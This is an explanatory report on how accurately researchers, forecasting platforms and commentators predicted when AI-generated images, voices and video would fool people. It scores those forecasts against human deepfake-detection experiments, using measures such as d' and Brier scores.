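# How well forecasters predicted when synthetic media would fool ordinary people

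## What it means to fool people, and how it is measured

Synthetic media are images, sound or video that a machine-learning system has produced or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Since 2016, AI researchers, commentators and users of forecasting platforms have given dates or probabilities for when people would no longer be able to tell synthetic media from the real thing. Forecasting platforms are websites, such as Metaculus and Manifold, where many people put probabilities on questions that are later resolved. Over the same years, experimenters have measured how often people can tell. The forecasts are hard to compare with the experiments because "people can't tell" might describe a volunteer with unlimited time who knows that half the pictures are fake, or someone scrolling past a clip on a phone, and people's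 ability to tell often differs between the two situations.

### Kinds of synthetic media

Much of the research on generated still images concerns faces, which in earlier experiments came from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network generates pictures, a second classifies pictures as generated or photographic, and the first is trained to make pictures that the second misclassifies. StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, produces portraits that researchers often also call deepfakes, even though the people in them do not exist. Diffusion models, which came later, start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text description. They can produce whole scenes as well as portraits. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe's Firefly are diffusion models.

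Synthetic speech comes from either text-to-speech, which turns written words into audio, or voice conversion, which makes a recording of one speaker sound like another. Either technique can produce a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice.

*Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of how well people spot deepfakes, with a literature search that ran to December 2023. Almost all the images and videos in those studies were face swaps or lip-syncs, which both start from real footage. A face swap puts one person's face on another person's head, while lip-sync redraws a person's mouth to match new audio.

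In fully generated video, the system makes every frame without underlying footage, usually from a text prompt or a still picture, so viewers cannot look for a seam between a real head and a false face.

### The standard experiment

In the usual experiment, people see or hear a mix of real and fake items and label each one. *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces* (Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg, 2022) followed this design with 50 StyleGAN2 faces, not selected for quality, and 50 photographs from the collection used to train StyleGAN2. Each participant judged 20 of the 100 images. Overall accuracy was only just above chance, and none of the simple interventions the researchers tried improved it significantly.

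Other experimenters ask different questions. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, Mai and colleagues (2023) played some listeners a human and a synthetic clip of the same sentence and asked which was fake. Ebner and colleagues had about 2,200 people rate 200 faces from 1 (fake) to 10 (real), as Science News described in *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*. Pairs are easier than single items because the viewer can compare. One study in Somoray and colleagues' review used both formats, and people got 75.43% right with pairs and 69.92% with items in sequence.

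Across the studies in that review, average accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 75.43% when participants were asked directly. Somoray and colleagues judged the study designs too different to combine the results into a single figure, although a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers, cited in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), did pool results of this kind.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate, accuracy and sensitivity

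The detection rate (H) is the share of fakes that people correctly call fake. The false alarm rate (F) is the share of real items they wrongly call fake. Accuracy is the share of all items they judge correctly. When half the items are fake, accuracy equals 0.5 + (H − F)/2, according to notes from the University of Birmingham. Guessing then gives an accuracy of 50%.

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate beside it. Take two viewers, with invented numbers, who each judge 100 fakes and 100 real items:

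| Viewer (invented) | Fakes called fake | Real items called fake | Accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 62.5% | about 0.67 |
| B | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% | 0 |

A and B both have a detection rate of 50%, but A says "fake" twice as often for fake items as for real ones. B says it equally often for both, so B cannot tell them apart.

The last column is sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime". It measures how well people separate fakes from real items:

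d' = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.25) is about −0.67, which makes A's sensitivity 0 − (−0.67) = 0.67. The formula assumes that every item gives the viewer some impression of fakeness, and that these impressions form one bell curve for real items and another for fakes. The distance between the two peaks is d', so when d' is zero the curves coincide. The viewer calls everything above some threshold fake, and a more suspicious viewer sets a lower threshold without changing d'. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas for this and the other common designs. The theory also explains why pairs are easier to judge. With a d' of 0.67, a viewer would pick the fake out of a pair about 68% of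 the time but could get at most about 63% right on single items.

People's threshold for calling something fake matters a good deal in practice. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, 1,276 people judged images, audio and video in a format that imitated a news feed. They were right on 38.8% of the synthetic items and 64.6% of the authentic ones. They called most items of both kinds real and could barely tell them apart, with a d' of roughly 0.09. The 38.8% doesn't show that the fakes were more convincing than authentic items, because people also called about 35% of the authentic items fake.

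The formula fails for a viewer who makes no mistakes, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. Researchers correct for this in slightly different ways. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*, added half an item to every count. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), a participant who caught all 27 fakes counted as having caught 26.5.

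Studies sometimes use the same name for opposite errors. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) uses "false positive" for a fake that the viewer accepts as genuine, and reports a rate of 26.68%, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 73%. Most other researchers use the term for a real item that the viewer calls fake.

### Three tests of being fooled

Under the typical-output test, synthetic media fool people when people cannot tell the ordinary output of the systems available at the time from real media. Bray and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test for one kind of picture, because it used whatever StyleGAN2 produced.

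The best-system test counts people as fooled when they call the output of at least one available system fake no more often than they call real media fake, which means that d' for that system is zero or below. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) provides the data to apply this test to still images in 2024. On portraits, people caught 76% of Midjourney's fakes, 74% of Stable Diffusion's and 73% of Firefly's, and called about 29% of real portraits fake, so none of the three passed. The same experiment included a generated image that only 32% of viewers caught. A forecast that there would be fakes most people take for photographs had therefore come true by then, but a forecast that a system would pass the best-system test had not, at least on the evidence of these three generators.

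The unwarned test measures whether people take a fake for real when nobody has told them to look for fakes. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, used a well-made deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise. One group watched five authentic clips of him, and a second group watched four of those clips and the deepfake, with no warning. When the researchers asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary, 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said yes, so the deepfake attracted no extra notice.

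A third group saw the same clips as the second after a warning that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% identified the deepfake without also naming a genuine clip. This is a strict measure, since nearly half the group named more than one clip and were therefore counted as wrong. Among those who named a single clip, around two in five chose correctly, compared with the one in five expected by chance. So the warning helped some people find the fake, but it made many others suspicious of real footage.

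Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, got a different result without a warning. They showed 200 people speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, some of them lip-sync deepfakes with machine-made voices, and asked only what came to mind. People voiced suspicion about 32.4% of the deepfake videos and 6% of the real ones. When the researchers asked a different group whether each speech was fabricated, people caught 72% of the same set of deepfakes. People who weren't asked therefore suspected fewer than half as many deepfakes, but they still suspected deepfakes more often than real videos.

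The two experiments that gave viewers no warning are hard to reconcile exactly. The Cruise experiment used one unusually good fake with neutral content, made by a visual effects artist, while Groh and colleagues used sixteen fakes in which presidents said things they might not say. The question in the Cruise experiment was also imprecise, since a third of people found something odd in five authentic clips. I would give more weight to the larger set of fakes in judging how typical material did at the time, and take the Cruise clip as evidence of what the best material could do. Across the unwarned studies in the review by Somoray and colleagues, detection ranged from 0% to 83.5%, so we can't safely generalize that people don't notice fakes unless warned.

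### What moves the results

Whether to warn participants is one of several experimental choices that can shift a result by ten points or more. Josephs and colleagues varied four others, using silent twelve-second clips of faces. Half the clips were face-manipulation deepfakes from a public research collection. About 180 people took part in each condition, and they were told after each answer whether it was right. In the table, accuracy and d' are calculated from the two rates.

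| Condition | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: half fakes, no time limit | 73% | 28% | 73% | 1.20 |
| Only one clip in five fake | 55% | 16% | 78% | 1.12 |
| Clips cut to two seconds | 65% | 28% | 69% | 0.97 |
| Viewers counting digits as they watch | 67% | 31% | 68% | 0.94 |
| Heavily compressed video | 66% | 40% | 63% | 0.67 |

In the row with rare fakes, people missed far more fakes than at baseline, but their accuracy rose because most clips were real and they called most clips real. Their d' hardly changed (Josephs and colleagues found no significant difference), but their threshold did. When fakes are scarce, people want stronger evidence before calling a clip fake. Outside the laboratory, fakes are usually rarer than one in five.

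Groh and colleagues also varied the share of fakes, between 20% and 80%, and found no significant effect on overall accuracy. But the threshold for calling something fake moved in the opposite direction from Josephs and colleagues' study. People who saw mostly fakes caught 5.8 percentage points fewer of them and were 7.2 points better on the real speeches. A likely reason is that Josephs and colleagues' viewers could learn from the corrections how common fakes were, while Groh and colleagues gave no feedback until the end. Someone who expects an even mix may start to doubt their own judgment after calling a dozen speeches fake in a row.

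Viewing time matters for stills as well as clips. Kamali and colleagues showed pictures for a random length of time, and people caught 72% of the generated images at one second, 77% at five seconds and 82% at twenty. For one image, the rate rose from 27% at one second to 70% at twenty. Accuracy on real photographs stopped improving at about five seconds, presumably because a longer look can reveal a flaw in a fake, such as a six-fingered hand, but nothing in a real photograph proves it real. Replays should help with clips for the same reason, but viewers in the two-second condition above had no second look. People do use the controls when they have them. In Groh and colleagues' third experiment, they pressed play or pause 15 percentage points more often with silent video than with audio.

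Sound usually helps the viewer. When the fake speeches had voice actors, people judged 64% of silent videos correctly and 86% of the same videos with sound. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, people who watched thirty clips with sound judged 55.9% correctly, while a separate group who watched them without sound judged 50.7% correctly. The advantage depends on the quality of the voice. People caught 83% of the deepfakes with voice actors and 72% of those with text-to-speech trained on the presidents' own voices.

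Hand-picking may be the least visible of these choices. Kamali and colleagues generated more than 3,000 images and kept the 450 that did not look fake at first glance. They later reran a sample of the same prompts and kept every image. The hand-picked images were harder to spot than 84% of the unpicked ones, and the average gap ranged from 7.8 percentage points for Midjourney to 19 for Firefly. Forgers will choose which images to use, so hand-picked images suit the best-system test, while unpicked ones suit the typical-output test.

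Experimenters also leave out some of the easiest and hardest items. Kamali and colleagues excluded images that more than 90% of people judged correctly from their averages, which slightly understates people's accuracy. Josephs and colleagues removed the clumsiest deepfakes, but also any that they could not themselves distinguish from the real face, so participants never saw the most successful fakes. When a study uses few items, the choice of items can decide the result. Groh and colleagues describe a case in which people did clearly better than chance on 166 videos from one collection, while Köbis and colleagues, using 11 of those videos, found no such ability.

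### What makes a forecast scorable

Scoring a forecast requires a date or a probability, a rule for deciding whether the event has happened, and an outcome. "Soon you won't be able to trust your eyes" has none of these. The written rules are called resolution criteria, and for synthetic media the result depends mostly on them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a platform had asked whether AI images would be "indistinguishable from photographs" by the end of 2024. On Kamali and colleagues' data, the answer is no under the best-system test, but yes if a single image that most people take for a photograph is enough. If the rule were that viewers catch fewer than half of the fakes, the answer would be no overall, but 43% of the images would meet it at one second of viewing and 17% with unlimited time.

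Many forecasters give a median forecast, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A median of 2024 amounts to a probability of 50% that the event happens by 2024. Others state the probability directly, for a fixed date. The usual way to grade those is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

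Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. In another invented example, a forecaster gives 80%, 60% and 10% to three events, and only the first happens. The squared gaps are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, so the score, which is their average, is about 0.14. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, whatever happens.

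A median date has no useful Brier score, because the probability at the median is 50% by definition and the score is 0.25 whether or not the event happens by then. The natural measure for a median is how many years it missed by. If the event has still not happened, we know only that the median was too early by at least the time that has passed since that date. A single probability is also weak evidence about a forecaster, because someone who says 80% should be wrong one time in five.

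Finally, the outcome needs a date, and experiments give only a rough one. Kamali and colleagues collected responses between February and August 2024 and published their results in 2025. If people do no better than chance, the fakes were good enough by the time of testing, and may have been good enough a year earlier. Better-than-chance results are less conclusive, at least for the best-system test, because the researchers may not have tried the best generator available.

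## The first dated forecasts, 2016 and 2017

In April 2016, users of Metaculus put probabilities on three questions that shared the title "A is in the I of the beholder". In May and June, 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when machines would be able to do 32 tasks, three of which called for realistic sound or video. In July 2017, The Economist printed an estimate by Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced GANs in 2014, of when convincing fake YouTube videos might be possible. The technology changed a good deal in those fifteen months, so Goodfellow had seen systems that the 2016 forecasters had not.

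### What systems could do

Speech was the furthest along. Digital assistants such as Apple's Siri spoke by stringing together short recorded fragments, and they sounded truly realistic only in phrases that suited those fragments. *Fake news evolves* (The Economist, 2017) described a newer method, which trained a neural network on the statistical properties of recordings and had it generate the sound directly, millisecond by millisecond. DeepMind, Baidu and the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms all published highly realistic systems of this kind in the year before that article. DeepMind's system, WaveNet, came out in September 2016. Someone with enough recordings of a politician's speeches could use such a system to put new sentences in the politician's voice, though only large technology companies then had the computing power. The researchers' survey closed in June 2016, so its respondents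 answered before any of these systems had appeared.

Generated pictures were mostly small. A GAN could draw a bird from a one-sentence description at the size of a postage stamp, and at a glance the result passed for a photograph. Mike Tyka, an artist at Google, had generated imaginary faces 768 pixels across, more than twice the size of anything earlier. By the end of 2017, researchers had used GANs to make many portraits of nonexistent celebrities, which The Decoder described as authentic-looking.

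Fully generated video was much further behind. In 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a GAN on more than two million Flickr videos. Inside Science reported that when given a still image of a place such as a beach, train station or golf course, the GAN generated the next few seconds of the scene, with waves breaking or people walking on the grass. According to Scientific American, the clips tricked people 20% of the time when compared with real footage. If viewers were choosing between a real clip and a fake one, guessing would have fooled them 50% of the time, so they could usually tell which was real.

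Altering real footage was easier, and people had been doing it for a long time. Scientific American's *Clicks, Lies and Videotape* traces the approach to Video Rewrite, a 1997 program from the Interval Research Corporation that cut up and reused film. Twenty years later, Stanford researchers were testing Face2Face, which captures and manipulates a face in real time, according to Crikey. In July 2017, Suwajanakorn and colleagues showed a lip-synced video of Barack Obama that their system had generated from audio clips. Paste's *The Obama Marionette* (2017) called it "already pretty damn convincing", while *How Relevant is the Turing Test* (2019) said a careful viewer would notice minor inconsistencies. Each is one writer's impression, without a detection rate. Both could be right, since a clip can look fine in passing and fail under inspection.

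The German artist Mario Klingemann showed how easy it had become to make crude fake video. He used a GAN to make a clip in a few days on a desktop computer. It showed the French singer Françoise Hardy, looking about twenty, speaking with the voice of Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to President Trump. The clip was wobbly and pixelated, and The Economist thought a competent visual-effects shop could do much better. So a well-funded forger could already make good fake video in 2017, but forecasters could not know how soon software would do it automatically and well.

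### How the 2016 survey worked

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts of AI progress, ran the survey of researchers with three colleagues. They contacted 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues in machine learning, and 21% responded (Grace et al., 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). Respondents had fewer citations and less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1) than a sample of non-respondents. These differences probably had little effect on the forecast dates, because neither seniority nor citations predicted how soon a respondent expected human-level AI.

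Each respondent got four of the 32 tasks at random, so between 24 and 52 people answered for each task. A speech researcher might have been asked when a robot would be able to build with LEGO and never have seen the question about speech. The results therefore describe what machine-learning researchers in general expected, which may differ from what specialists in each task expected.

The survey asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning that a top laboratory with ample resources could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would choose to. This is a loose condition, because no system has to exist or have been tested on listeners. If a system demonstrated in 2023 took a year to build, the task was feasible by 2022 at the latest. If nobody has demonstrated a system, the task may still be feasible, and a scorer has to guess. The condition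 is close to this report's best-system test, except that the best system may be hypothetical.

Half of the questions about dates came in one wording and half in another:

- Under the fixed-probability wording, respondents gave the number of years until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.
- Under the fixed-year wording, they gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The paper has 25 years for the middle value, but the questionnaire, which AI Impacts published as *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, has 20.)

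Either way, Grace and colleagues had three points for each person and task. Through these they fitted a gamma curve, one of a family of smooth curves that start at zero and climb towards 100%, choosing the curve with the smallest squared distance from the three answers. This gave each respondent i a curve F_i(t), the probability that the task is feasible within t years. They then averaged the curves over the n respondents:

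F(t) = (1/n) × Σ F_i(t)

The published median is the time t at which F(t), the average of the respondents' probabilities, reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's answer. Suppose one respondent gives a task a 90% chance within ten years and another gives it 20%. The average is 55%, so the published median falls a little before ten years, although the second respondent thinks the task unlikely by then.

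### How the wording changed the answers

Respondents gave different forecasts under the two wordings, although both ask about the same curve and consistent respondents would answer them the same way. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The typical respondent asked for a year put an even chance on it 40 years out, while the typical respondent asked for a probability gave it only a 30% chance within 40 years. The gap was wider for the automation of AI research as a job, with an even chance in 50 years when the question asked for a year and a 10% chance within 50 years when it asked for a probability.

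AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* names this pattern, in which people forecast later dates when they have to state the probability for a given year. AI Impacts has not seen it outside its own surveys and does not know which wording produces better forecasts. Grace and colleagues did not know either, so they averaged the results from both wordings.

The wording mattered less for the tasks that involve realistic sound and video. The table compares the median answers under each wording, from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), with the published medians. The years in the third column are counted from mid-2016 and rounded to the nearest year.

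| Task | Respondents | Published median | Years until 10% / 50% / 90% chance | Chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording that passes for a voice actor | 43 | 9 years (2025) | 5 / 10 / 15 | 50% / 90% / 99% |
| Song that passes for a particular artist's | 41 | 10.8 years (2027) | 5 / 10 / 20 | 60% / 75% / 99% |
| Realistic video of a scene from a new angle | 42 | 11.6 years (2028) | 5 / 10 / 20 | 50% / 70% / 99% |

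Under both wordings, respondents gave the voice and the scene a 50% chance within ten years. The fixed-year wording usually produced lower probabilities, but for the song it produced 60%, against 50% under the other wording. In the 20-year forecasts the usual pattern returned for the scene, with 70% from respondents who named probabilities and 90% from those who named years. The wording therefore makes little difference to what the survey implies for 2026, but more difference to how sure the researchers were that these things would be possible by 2036.

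The published median for the song, 10.8 years, is later than the middle answer under either wording of the question. Averaging the curves takes into account how low the low probabilities are, so a few strong doubters can make the date later even when most respondents expect the task within ten years.

The decimals in the published medians suggest more precision than the answers had. For 13 of the 32 tasks, the median answers under the fixed-probability wording were five years for a 10% chance and ten years for a 50% chance. These include all three tasks in the table, as well as assembling any LEGO set, transcribing accented speech in a noisy room, and having a two-legged robot outrun the fastest humans over five kilometres. Respondents seem to have used ten years as a default for tasks they thought were hard but likely to be achieved.

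Another task was to compose a song good enough for the US Top 40, and comparing its forecasts with those for the imitation song supports the same conclusion. Respondents who named years gave both songs the same medians of 5, 10 and 20 years, but those who named probabilities gave the imitation a 60% chance within ten years and the hit only 27.5%.

### What the three tasks asked for

The voice task was to "take a written passage and output a recording" that an expert listener can't distinguish from a voice actor. This is presumably harder than fooling ordinary people, so researchers who expected machines to do it by about 2025 should have expected them to fool ordinary people earlier. The survey didn't ask how much earlier. It also didn't specify how long the passage was, how many recordings the expert would hear, or whether doing slightly better than guessing counts as distinguishing. A machine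 might pass with one neutral sentence and fail with a page of dialogue. The task didn't require cloning a particular person's voice, since any convincing voice would do.

The song task required a machine to produce a song "indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist", and the survey's example was one that experienced listeners can't tell from a new song by Taylor Swift. This is the only one of the 32 tasks in which a machine imitates an identifiable person, so it is the closest to a deepfake. It requires much more than cloning a voice, because the machine also has to write and arrange a song in the artist's style.

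The video task gave the machine a short video of a scene. The machine had to build a 3D model from it and use the model to make a "realistic video" of the scene from a different camera position. The survey's example was a video of a walk through a house, made from footage that took a very different path through the same house. The task did not require fooling anyone, and the survey gave no test for "realistic". The machine also had to get the layout right, so it could fail by putting rooms in the wrong places even if every viewer took its footage for real.

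None of the 32 tasks in the period's most systematic forecast involved fake footage of people or generated photographs, so it made no direct prediction about face swaps, lip-syncs or fake portraits. The scene task is a poor substitute because it tests spatial reconstruction more than deception. The remaining tasks covered translation, games, robotics, mathematics, answering questions and writing.

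By December 2026 only the voice median had passed. The song and scene medians fall in 2027 and 2028. The fixed-year answers are probabilities for the middle of 2026, so in principle they can already be scored. The 50% answers for the voice and the scene get a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the outcome, but the song's 60% would score 0.16 if the task was feasible by then and 0.36 if it was not. AI Impacts ran very similar surveys in 2022 and 2023, and a separate analysis in 2023 re-scored the 2016 answers.

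### Three questions on Metaculus

Metaculus posted *A is in the I of the beholder #1*, subtitled "Wait, is this video for real?", a month before the researchers' survey opened. It posted *A is in the I of the beholder #2* and *A is in the I of the beholder #3* (both 2016) within the next four days. All three resolved No. The first question's dates come from *FOReCAst dev.jsonl*, a data file of past forecasting questions, and the Brier scores are calculated from the probabilities.

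| Question | Forecasters | Probability of Yes (range shown on the site) | Opened | Resolved | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1: "Wait, is this video for real?" | 103 | 63% (48–75%) | 5 April 2016 | 16 November 2017 | 0.40 |
| #2: "Wow this AI is very realistic" | 110 | 41% (25–48%) | 7 April 2016 | 19 January 2019 | 0.17 |
| #3: "it's beAIutiful!" | 69 | 48% (19–53%) | 9 April 2016 | 3 June 2017 | 0.23 |

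The archived question pages include the titles, probabilities and outcomes, but neither they nor the data file include the resolution criteria. The titles are too vague to replace the criteria. The first mentions a video, but we don't know what kind of video, who had to believe it was real, or under what conditions.

We don't know the deadlines either. The second question closed to new forecasts in October 2016 and resolved more than two years later. The third closed in September 2016 and resolved nine months later. Without knowing the rules, we can't tell whether a No means that a system failed a test or that nobody ran the test in time.

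Since the outcome was 0 each time, each Brier score is the probability squared: 0.63² is 0.40, 0.41² is 0.17 and 0.48² is 0.23. The average is about 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 of a forecaster who always says 50%. Only the first question scored worse than 0.25. If the crowd had settled on 59% there instead of 63%, the average would have been just under 0.25.

Three related questions from the same week, probably answered by many of the same forecasters, are also closer to one test of the crowd than to three. We can conclude little more from the record than that the Metaculus crowd was too optimistic about whatever the first question described.

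Metaculus' own scoring agrees, and adds a detail about the first question. On its baseline score, higher is better and a constant 50% earns zero. When a question resolves No, a forecast of p earns

100 × (1 + log₂(1 − p))

and the site averages this over the life of the question. The three scores were −56.8, 13.6 and 2.1. A forecaster who had held 63% on the first question throughout would have earned about −43. The crowd did worse than that, which suggests that its probability stood above 63% for a good part of the time and came down before the end.

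### Goodfellow's three years

In The Economist's article of 1 July 2017, Goodfellow suggested, "when pressed for an estimate", that "YouTube fakes that are very plausible may be possible within three years", which means by July 2020. Others thought it might take longer, but all agreed, according to the article, that it would happen eventually. Goodfellow was at OpenAI when the magazine spoke to him and had moved to Google Brain, Google's AI research division, by the time it went to print.

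The case for a short timeline in 2017 rested largely on how fast related technology had improved. In five years, similar algorithms had cut the error rate in classifying photographs from 25% to a few percent, and The Economist wrote that people expected image generation to make similar progress. But GANs were still making postage-stamp-sized images of birds, and a video needs many consistent frames each second. People who thought of the task as generating video from nothing therefore had good reason to expect it to take more than three years, though the lip-synced Obama video, which came out the same month, could reasonably have led others to expect less.

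Goodfellow's estimate includes a date and a medium, unlike most warnings of the time, but it has no probability, and a claim that something "may be possible" is hard to prove wrong. The Economist paraphrased him, so the exact wording may be the magazine's. "Very plausible" is a weaker standard than "indistinguishable", the word used in the survey's song task, and it doesn't specify who has to find the video plausible.

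The verdict depends heavily on the meaning of "generation". If it covers any convincing fake, however expensive, a visual-effects shop could arguably have met the condition in 2017. If it means video that a model makes without real footage to alter, the condition was far off, since viewers usually picked out the MIT system's clips of beaches and golf courses as fake. A reading between these two covers cheap, mostly automatic alteration of real footage, such as a face swap or a lip-sync.

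That middle reading best fits Goodfellow's other remarks from 2017. In a talk that November, covered by MIT Technology Review in *AI Could Set Us Back 100 Years* (2017), Goodfellow said that making fake images good enough to fool people used to take enormous resources, and that GANs were changing this. His concern was the falling cost of fakes. YouTube viewers also usually have no warning that a clip may be false. The fairest version of the forecast is therefore that, by July 2020, someone without a film studio's budget could make a video of a person that viewers would accept as real if they hadn't been warned.

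## Warnings about fake video and its harms, 2018 to 2020, and how they turned out

Goodfellow's 2017 estimate was about what fake video would look like, but from 2018 many people also forecast its effects. Reddit users had begun swapping celebrities' faces into pornographic videos in 2017, and a program called FakeApp soon let people without technical training do the same. Politicians and journalists began to ask whether a fake video could swing an election.

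Forecasts of realism and forecasts of harm should be scored separately, because how real a fake looks does not determine how much harm it does. In 2019 someone altered a real video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, to make her speech sound slurred. The edit required no machine learning, and Valley News reported that the video had more than 3 million views.

### Hao Li's two forecasts

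Hao Li, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California whose start-up, Pinscreen, made digital avatars, gave two different forecasts for perfect deepfakes in one week. On Wednesday 18 September 2019, at a conference run by MIT Technology Review, he put Vladimir Putin's face on the magazine's editor-in-chief in a live demonstration, which TechSpot did not find especially convincing. According to Futurism's *Deepfake Pioneer*, Li told the audience that easy-to-use tools for fakes that the naked eye could hardly detect were two to three years away, which meant between September 2021 and September 2022. On Friday 20 September he told CNBC that everyday people would be able to make "perfectly real" deepfakes in six to twelve months, which meant between March and September 2020.

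When CNBC asked what had changed, Li said in an email quoted by Business Insider that he had had to "recalibrate" because of recent developments, including Zao, a Chinese app that puts a user's face into scenes from films and television. He added that researchers in some ways already knew how to make perfect fakes, but still needed to train on more data and implement the method. In an October interview for WBUR's *Perfect Deepfake Tech Could Arrive Sooner Than Expected*, he said Zao impressed him because it worked from a single picture and anyone could use it.

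Zao can't explain the whole revision, because it came out on 30 August and topped China's iOS download chart that weekend, almost three weeks before the MIT talk. It also did something easier than what Li was predicting. Zao's makers chose the clips, as Li pointed out to WBUR, and software that works on a fixed set of clips may fail on arbitrary footage. Such a large change in two days suggests that Li had no firm estimate, and a range from six months to three years probably describes his view better than either forecast.

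Li said at the time that the naked eye could still catch most deepfakes, although a few, made with enough effort, were very convincing. He was therefore predicting that the fakes ordinary people typically made with such tools would become perfect, which is a demanding version of the typical-output test. He went further on WBUR, saying that even the best possible algorithm would not be able to distinguish a perfect deepfake from real video.

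A year earlier, in the summer of 2018, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, had written that deepfakes were probably less than five years from fooling "the untrained ear and eye", according to InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election*. This forecast, which ran to mid-2023, was less demanding because the fakes had only to fool ordinary people, not to be perfect.

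### How often people spotted the face swaps of the time

Researchers had already begun testing people on fakes of this kind. In *FaceForensics++* (2019), Andreas Rössler and colleagues altered 1,000 YouTube clips of people facing the camera, using four methods. DeepFakes, which had spread through online forums, and FaceSwap, an older graphics technique, both replace the whole face. Face2Face transfers another person's expressions to the face in the clip. The researchers used NeuralTextures to redraw only the region around the mouth.

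The researchers showed 204 people, most of them computer science students, 60 single frames each. Half the frames were real. Each frame stayed on screen for two, four or six seconds, and the viewer then said whether it was real or fake. Accuracy was 68.7% on uncompressed frames, 66.6% on lightly compressed ones and 58.7% on frames compressed as heavily as low-quality online video. Viewing time made no significant difference. The table shows how often viewers called each kind of frame fake, with d' calculated from those rates.

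| Frames | Uncompressed | Light compression | Heavy compression | d', uncompressed | d', heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | 78% | 78% | 73% | 1.54 | 0.93 |
| FaceSwap | 76% | 75% | 64% | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| Face2Face | 50% | 50% | 44% | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| NeuralTextures | 32% | 31% | 39% | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Real | 22% | 25% | 38% | | |

People caught about three-quarters of the face swaps, the kind of fake Li had in mind, unless heavy compression hid the flaws. They did much worse when only the expression or the mouth had changed. Under heavy compression, the detection rate for NeuralTextures rose from 32% to 39%, but viewers also called far more real frames fake, and their d' fell almost to zero. If the researchers spread the images evenly, the 39% rests on about 500 judgments, so the one-point gap between it and the rate at which viewers called real frames fake is well within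 chance. A 2019 system therefore came about as close to passing the best-system test as an experiment of this size could show, but only with blurry stills. Similarly, in an earlier study by the same group, *FaceForensics* (2018), the 14 participants were right about half the time on heavily compressed Face2Face images.

NeuralTextures fakes were easier to spot as videos than as still frames. In *VideoForensicsHQ* (2020), 61 people, most of them computer scientists with little knowledge of face manipulation, judged 39 videos. They called 85.7% of the NeuralTextures videos fake, although the videos came from the same collection as the frames that had fooled most viewers as stills. This is probably because frames that look fine one at a time don't fit together smoothly in motion. The researchers had also made better fakes, and participants called only 34.2% of those fake, compared with 15% of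 the real videos. Participants usually took these better fakes for real, but suspected them more than twice as often as real footage (a d' of about 0.63).

That result, published in May 2020, also bears on Goodfellow's forecast of very plausible YouTube fakes by July 2020. The researchers worked without a film studio. Their viewers knew that some videos were fake and still accepted two-thirds of the new fakes as real. Without that warning, people would presumably have accepted more.

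For *Deepfake detection* (2020), Pavel Korshunov and Sébastien Marcel hand-picked 60 face-swap videos and 60 originals from a database that Facebook had provided for a public detection contest. According to *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022), 60 non-expert viewers judged 40 videos each and caught between 24.5% and 71.1% of the fakes, depending on difficulty. They called 17.8% of the real videos fake, so they flagged even the hardest fakes slightly more often than real videos. Two detection programs that Korshunov and Marcel ran on the videos did poorly on some fakes that people found very easy.

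*Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison of people and software in these years. Its two online studies compared 15,016 participants with the leading detection model at telling deepfakes from authentic videos. In one part, which Bray and colleagues describe, 304 paid participants judged twenty videos one at a time, and after each answer they saw the model's prediction and could change their own. Their accuracy before seeing the prediction was 66%.

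*Diverse Misinformation* (2022) compares that 66% with 65% for the model alone and 73% for people who had seen the model's prediction. People and the model made different kinds of mistakes, which is why the combination did better than either. But when the model was wrong, its prediction often made people less accurate. When Groh and colleagues altered the videos to disrupt how people perceive faces, people did worse and the model was mostly unaffected.

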